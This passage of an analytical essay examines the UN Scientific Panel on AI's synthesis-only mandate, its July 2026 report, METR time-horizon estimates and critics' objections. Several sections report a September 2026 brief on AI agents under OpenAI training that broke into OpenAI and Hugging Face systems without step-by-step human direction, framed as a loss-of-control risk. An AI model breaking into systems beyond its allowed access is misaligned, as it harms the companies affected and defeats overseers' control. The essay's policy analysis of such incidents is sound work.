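The argument from cost is stronger. The 2026 Safety Report lists 14 secretariat staff and a writing team of over 30, a small operation compared with a laboratory that tests frontier models. A body limited to the UN's existing resources could hardly afford more.

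Governments also have institutes that test AI models, and a UN laboratory would compete with them for the same few specialists. The ICC raised the risk of duplication in the 2025 talks. But when Pouget and colleagues wrote in 2024, only ten countries and the EU had committed to such institutes, and most of the world had no prospect of one. A UN research programme on how AI affects farmers in countries without an institute, for example, would duplicate very little.

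The last argument for limiting the panel to synthesis is that governments will accept a body that does no new research. Most accepted the panel, but the United States did not. The Safety Report is also limited to synthesis, and its 2026 list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States.

### Missing studies and missing access

Critics of synthesis complain that companies hold much of the evidence, that researchers have published little about poorer countries and smaller languages, and that peer review is slower than AI development. These complaints need different remedies.

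The complaint about companies is mainly about access to their information. Admitting grey literature helps, because developers publish test reports that never appear in journals. But it covers only what developers choose to release, and Pouget and colleagues expected competition and legal worries to influence that choice. Bengio and colleagues likewise found that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary.

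Permission to do research would not give the panel access to those files. Britain's AI Security Institute has the staff and the mandate to test models, but it still depends on others for access. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026) reported in October that Washington had dropped a request that US developers withhold new models from the institute. If one government's request can put a well-connected national laboratory's access in doubt, a UN panel with a research mandate but no legal powers would have even less secure access.

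The Panel can also get better access to data without a research mandate. Governments supply data to the UN's radiation committee, which evaluates it and makes no rules. They could do something similar for the Panel if their own laws first required developers to report test results and incidents. But the radiation committee has an easier task because its science is fairly stable and has less commercial value.

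The one exception is publicly available AI, which the Panel could test without a company's help. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, or pay for a public chatbot. Here the obstacles are the Panel's mandate and budget. Such tests would still not cover unreleased models or developers' internal records.

The shortage of studies on poorer countries is a real objection to synthesis, because better access cannot supply studies that nobody has done. Bengio and colleagues estimate that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while adoption probably remains below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They also report that AI systems perform worse in languages that are rare in their training data. A health ministry could learn these general findings from a synthesis, but not how well a chatbot answers medical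 questions in Hausa if no one has tested it.

Assessors can look beyond journal articles. The UN-backed biodiversity panel, IPBES, also uses Indigenous and local knowledge, and Velasco and colleagues want future panels to use more local knowledge too. They admit that reconciling different kinds of knowledge makes an assessment more complicated. Local knowledge also works better for problems people can observe, such as a chatbot's mistakes in their own language, than for hidden ones, such as bias in a lender's software.

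Another reply is that the panel can identify gaps in the research and let others fill them, as the Safety Report does in each section. This worked for the IPCC's report on 1.5°C because modelling groups already had the models and the money. Researchers in a country with few AI specialists may have neither, and identifying a gap in a UN report will not fund their work.

The complaint about speed is really about journals, since a synthesis can use preprints and appear more often. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, wrote that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report". They cited a study in which the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. They issued a first update nine months after the original report (AAP,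 *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*) and a second, on safeguards and risk management, on 25 November (Australian government, *Second key update*, 2025).

Frequent updates work best for AI systems' test scores, which researchers can produce in days. AI's effects on jobs or schooling take longer to appear and to measure, and a panel doing its own research would also have to wait for them. It would then need time to design the study and hire people, so a research mandate would do little to speed up its work.

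A power to commission studies would be best used to fill gaps that neither companies nor well-funded universities have much reason to fill. The developing countries' early request for such a power was aimed at these gaps. If another body did the commissioning, the Panel would not have to judge work it had ordered itself. The Panel could publish the question, a development bank or research council could choose and pay the team, and the Panel could then assess the result like any other study. Paragraph 1(a) would probably allow this as it stands, but someone else would have to provide the money.

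## The mandate in practice: the July 2026 report and the September 2026 brief

The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published their *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, 17 weeks later and just in time for the first Global Dialogue. Co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters at the launch that the writing took "about a month and a half", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The report's figures run only through May.

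### What went into the July report

The report is about 58 pages long, 12 of them references and appendices. After a chapter of general findings, the Panel covers seven domains: AI science; uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture, personal autonomy and child safety; and governance. Each domain gets one to four pages.

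The reference list has more than 380 entries, though at least six works appear twice, probably a sign of haste. It includes journal articles, conference papers, preprints, company documents, and reports by bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the OECD. The Panel cites the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to support its statement that leading developers now hold back models above certain risk thresholds. This is a reasonable use of developer evidence, because a company is the most authoritative source on its own policy.

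The IPCC would probably reject some of the Panel's sources, because it generally excludes newspapers and never accepts blogs. The Panel's figure for how fast ChatGPT reached 100 million users comes from a Reuters story about an analyst's note, and its sources also include a post from Google's company blog.

The Panel also relies on another synthesis, Bengio's International AI Safety Report, which it cites on points such as the information gap between companies and outsiders. This saved time, but the Panel may have inherited any mistakes in that report's selection of studies.

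The members affirm a "broad consensus" in a disclaimer and add that no member has to endorse every point. Ressa made a stronger claim by describing the report's contents as "the minimum we all agree on", which implies that every member accepts every point.

A few more weeks might have improved one passage. The Panel compares a US finding, that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations fell by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, with Danish data showing almost no effect on jobs, hours or pay. It treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. That may be true, but the US figure covers one age group and the Panel mentions no such limit for the Danish data, so the difference could also come from which workers the researchers counted. The Panel is more careful near the end of the report, where it writes that current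 research allows no clear conclusion about AI's effect on jobs.

### What the Panel says it may and may not do

That caution comes in chapter 4, which is two pages long. The Panel names seven areas, as examples, where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions":

- whether time savings on single tasks add up to growth across the economy
- the effect on jobs
- how far AI helps terrorists and other non-state actors misuse biology and chemistry
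- the environmental footprint
- the full impact of the supply chain, from mining to discarded hardware
- whether laws, codes and other governance instruments work
- how individual use of AI adds up to effects on culture and society

Under "Scope of mandate", the Panel discusses only the exclusion of military AI, which it reads to cover chemical and biological misuse to the extent that it concerns the military domain. The chapter does not cover the limit to existing research, or whether the Panel could run a survey or test a model. The closest it comes to original work is a remark that the Panel "has inventoried governance instruments". Elsewhere the Panel puts the number at over 40 types and cites a source for the count, so the inventory was probably a compilation and well within the mandate.

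The Panel plans to consult scientists and publish more thematic briefs, on subjects such as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. It also "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", an unusual offer from a body that stresses its independence. Governments could use this offer to ask for more than synthesis, though the Assembly would probably have to amend the mandate first.

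The ban on recommendations gets more attention. At the launch, several reporters asked why the Panel had not proposed anything, and one suggested that the IPCC had spent years describing climate change without recommending what to do about it, and that this had not worked. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to supply evidence. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example of what happens when facts and preferences mix.

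The Panel does not keep evidence and advice entirely apart. In the governance section, it writes that talks between developers, governments and scientists are "critical", that "more sustained processes are needed", and that a UN platform is a "promising option" for hosting them. A government would reasonably take this as advice.

### The evidence dilemma

Much of the report is about the evidence dilemma, a term the Panel takes from the Safety Report. Governments should base their decisions about AI on evidence, but clear evidence may come only after it is too late to act.

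Bengio used jobs to illustrate the problem. A labour-market study takes one or two years, he said, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. A ministry that waits for a firm answer on whether AI is closing off entry-level work may find that employers have already reorganised around systems nobody has studied, but if it acts on early signs, it may spend heavily on a problem that never develops. Bengio suggested choosing policies that would work whether AI advances quickly or levels off.

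In the report, the Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and lists three ways researchers can respond: building harder tests in which AI agents carry out realistic work, looking inside models for signs of dangerous behaviour, and tracking how systems behave after release. All three produce new evidence, so the Panel's mandate leaves them to others. A synthesis can help published findings reach ministries sooner, but it cannot speed up the research.

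Ressa made a similar point when a reporter asked what would close the gaps. She said official statisticians and independent evaluators need to see how AI systems behave in real use, under privacy protections, instead of relying on what developers choose to share, as they do today. She also named a common standard for reporting energy and water use, and more capacity to measure.

### One number, followed to its source

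The Panel writes in its summary that, according to "one study", the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. It does not name the study there, but the most likely source is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, because the reference list includes METR's original article of March 2025 and a later conference paper on the same work.

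METR gives AI models a large set of tasks and records how long skilled people take to complete the same tasks. It works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time and calls this the model's time horizon.

METR first estimated that task length doubled every seven months, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months as the doubling time in the plot that METR replaced in November. The Panel's range therefore appears to combine a slower long-run rate with a faster recent one and is probably not a margin of error, though few readers of the summary would guess this. Over a year, task length grows by a factor of about 3.3 at the slower rate and eight at the faster one.

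METR revised its estimates in early 2026, and *METR Time Horizons* interpreted the revision as a faster rate of growth, about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. This figure is based on METR's own time horizons, so it is the same kind of figure as the Panel's.

The set of tasks has changed, however. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original estimate mostly took people eight hours or less and were becoming too easy for the best models. In its early-2026 revision, METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, and either change could move the estimate even if the models stayed the same. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities METR tests were also getting harder to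 measure.

The measurements are also noisy. Cotra (2026) wrote in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated one new model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at either of the faster rates. A trend fitted to many models is steadier than a single estimate, and the longer tasks should help, but a gap of 0.4 months is still small relative to the noise.

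A figure of 3.6 months does not show that the Panel's figure of four months was out of date. The gap between 3.6 and seven months is more meaningful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI capability began rising faster in 2024, around the time models trained to reason at length arrived, though the same may not be true for tasks that are hard to check.

The Panel also predicted that if the trend continued, agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. The 12-hour estimate that Cotra described in March was already one and a half working days, though the model would fail at about half of such tasks. The Panel was right to limit its claim to certain software tasks. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

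### Critics of the July report

The Panel warns that AI companies largely design the safety tests of their own products. In their July critique, Tucker and colleagues argued that the Panel's claims about capabilities nevertheless rest heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", and that the Panel does not explain how it corrects for this. They used the same doubling time as an example.

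The example is weak because METR is not a developer. The Panel also took the data for its main chart of test scores from Epoch AI, an outside research group. But the chart shows the "best published score" without separating results that outsiders measured from those that companies announced. More importantly, the Panel has not told readers how it weighs a company's document against a journal article, so they cannot judge how much it discounted the developers' evidence, if at all. The Panel reviewed other people's results without repeating their tests, but in a United Nations text on the report, the UN technology envoy Amandeep Gill called the realities it describes "independently verified".

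Another complaint, from Tucker and colleagues, was that the Panel presented a "smoothed" consensus, although its job includes documenting where scientists differ. They wanted competing views set out with the reasons for each, and calibrated confidence ratings like the IPCC's. The Panel does explain disagreement in places, such as when it says that economic forecasts diverge because economists make different assumptions about adoption and new kinds of work. But readers cannot see where the 40 members disagree with one another. The reason may be that, by Ressa's account, the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, so the group built "toward the center". In a six-week drafting period, that approach tends to leave out the disputed risks on which governments most need to hear both sides.

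Tucker and colleagues also questioned the prominence of frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which they thought reflected the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. The imbalance is debatable, since the Panel devotes whole sections to languages, human rights and children, but it doesn't explain how it ranked its topics. The critics have some stake in the matter. Their lab had asked the UN for a more active panel in 2025, and they disclose that one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that proposed the Panel.

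*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) objected to the Panel's definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". Unlike the OECD's 2019 definition, the Panel's leaves out the people who design the systems and set their objectives, although elsewhere in the report the Panel traces harm to design decisions.

### The September brief

The Panel's second publication, on 21 September 2026, was a thematic brief titled *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It concerns an incident between May and July that year in which AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing each step.

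By its own account, the Panel drew on disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research. It gathered none of this evidence itself. *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (Washenko, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its official report on 26 August. The Panel therefore took less than four weeks to include it, which is far faster than an IPCC report and answers the complaint that synthesis always arrives late. The Panel also depended on METR for a second time, which is heavy reliance on one small organisation.

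In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio says three conditions that researchers had warned about came together in a real system that summer: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The Panel argues only that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones, and it gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but makes no recommendations.

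The Panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates beside the earlier versions. At the UN, that label usually means that editors have yet to correct the language and layout, and it is little guide to whether the science has been checked. Neither the press release nor the brief's web page describes a review by outside experts. Freedom from UN approval protects the Panel from governments but does not help it catch errors. A brief on one incident needs far less than the IPCC's rounds of review, but the Panel could easily have named a group of outside reviewers and given them a week to comment.

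### Whether one incident makes a synthesis

The brief fits the wording of the mandate. The Assembly lets the Panel issue thematic briefs and analyse existing research, and comparing several accounts of an event with earlier studies is a form of analysis. Calling a company's account of its own accident "research" is harder to justify, but the Assembly never defined the term, and without such documents the Panel would have had little to write about.

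The harder problem is that synthesis works by comparing findings that people reached separately. Comparing five studies of different groups of programmers can reveal errors in any one of them. But several accounts of one breach probably rest on much the same computer records, so if those records are incomplete, the accounts may all be wrong in the same way. The Panel could properly synthesise the wider research on misaligned AI, which helps show whether the agents' behaviour fits a pattern, but not whether OpenAI's account of the breach is complete.

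A brief comparing incidents at several companies would have been closer to a synthesis. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) asked why the Panel had picked this case and said they saw the same failures of testing and oversight across the leading developers. The Panel itself writes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern.

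The subject was also not among those the Panel had suggested in July, and Ressa had mentioned a big discussion about a brief on children. The Panel could hardly have listed the incident, which was still under way when the July report came out, and it had reserved the right to take up pressing issues as they arose. Still, the Panel has published no criteria for choosing subjects, so outsiders have to guess why this one came first.

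Tucker, Dignum and Ericson objected mainly to the framing. They argued that the Panel presented a company's failure to secure its systems as a mystery inside the model, and that it read the agents' written output as if it recorded humanlike motives. The first criticism is overstated. The Panel's press release calls neglected cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", and the brief discusses legal liability and attributes the agents' goal-directed behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training and access. The second criticism is stronger, because the Panel warns readers not to take words such as "goal" and "try" as signs of a humanlike mind, but then writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the benefit of the group.

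### Ties to funders

Four days after the brief appeared, the British outlet Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026). Ahmed reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, AI companies it assessed, and that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" after the outlet's investigation.

Such ties do not prove that anyone slanted the evidence, and a brief about an OpenAI failure does not obviously favour OpenAI. But members of a body that only synthesises research exercise their power mainly by choosing which incident to examine, which studies to include and whose investigation to trust. The Assembly requires the panel's members to disclose their interests, which the United Nations presents as a safeguard of their impartiality. In July, Tucker and colleagues found no declarations by individual members in the report.

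The IPCC also keeps its authors' declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues proposed a similar committee for the Panel, with rules on when members must step aside. A member with a stake in a company would then not help judge the reliability of that company's account of its own accident.
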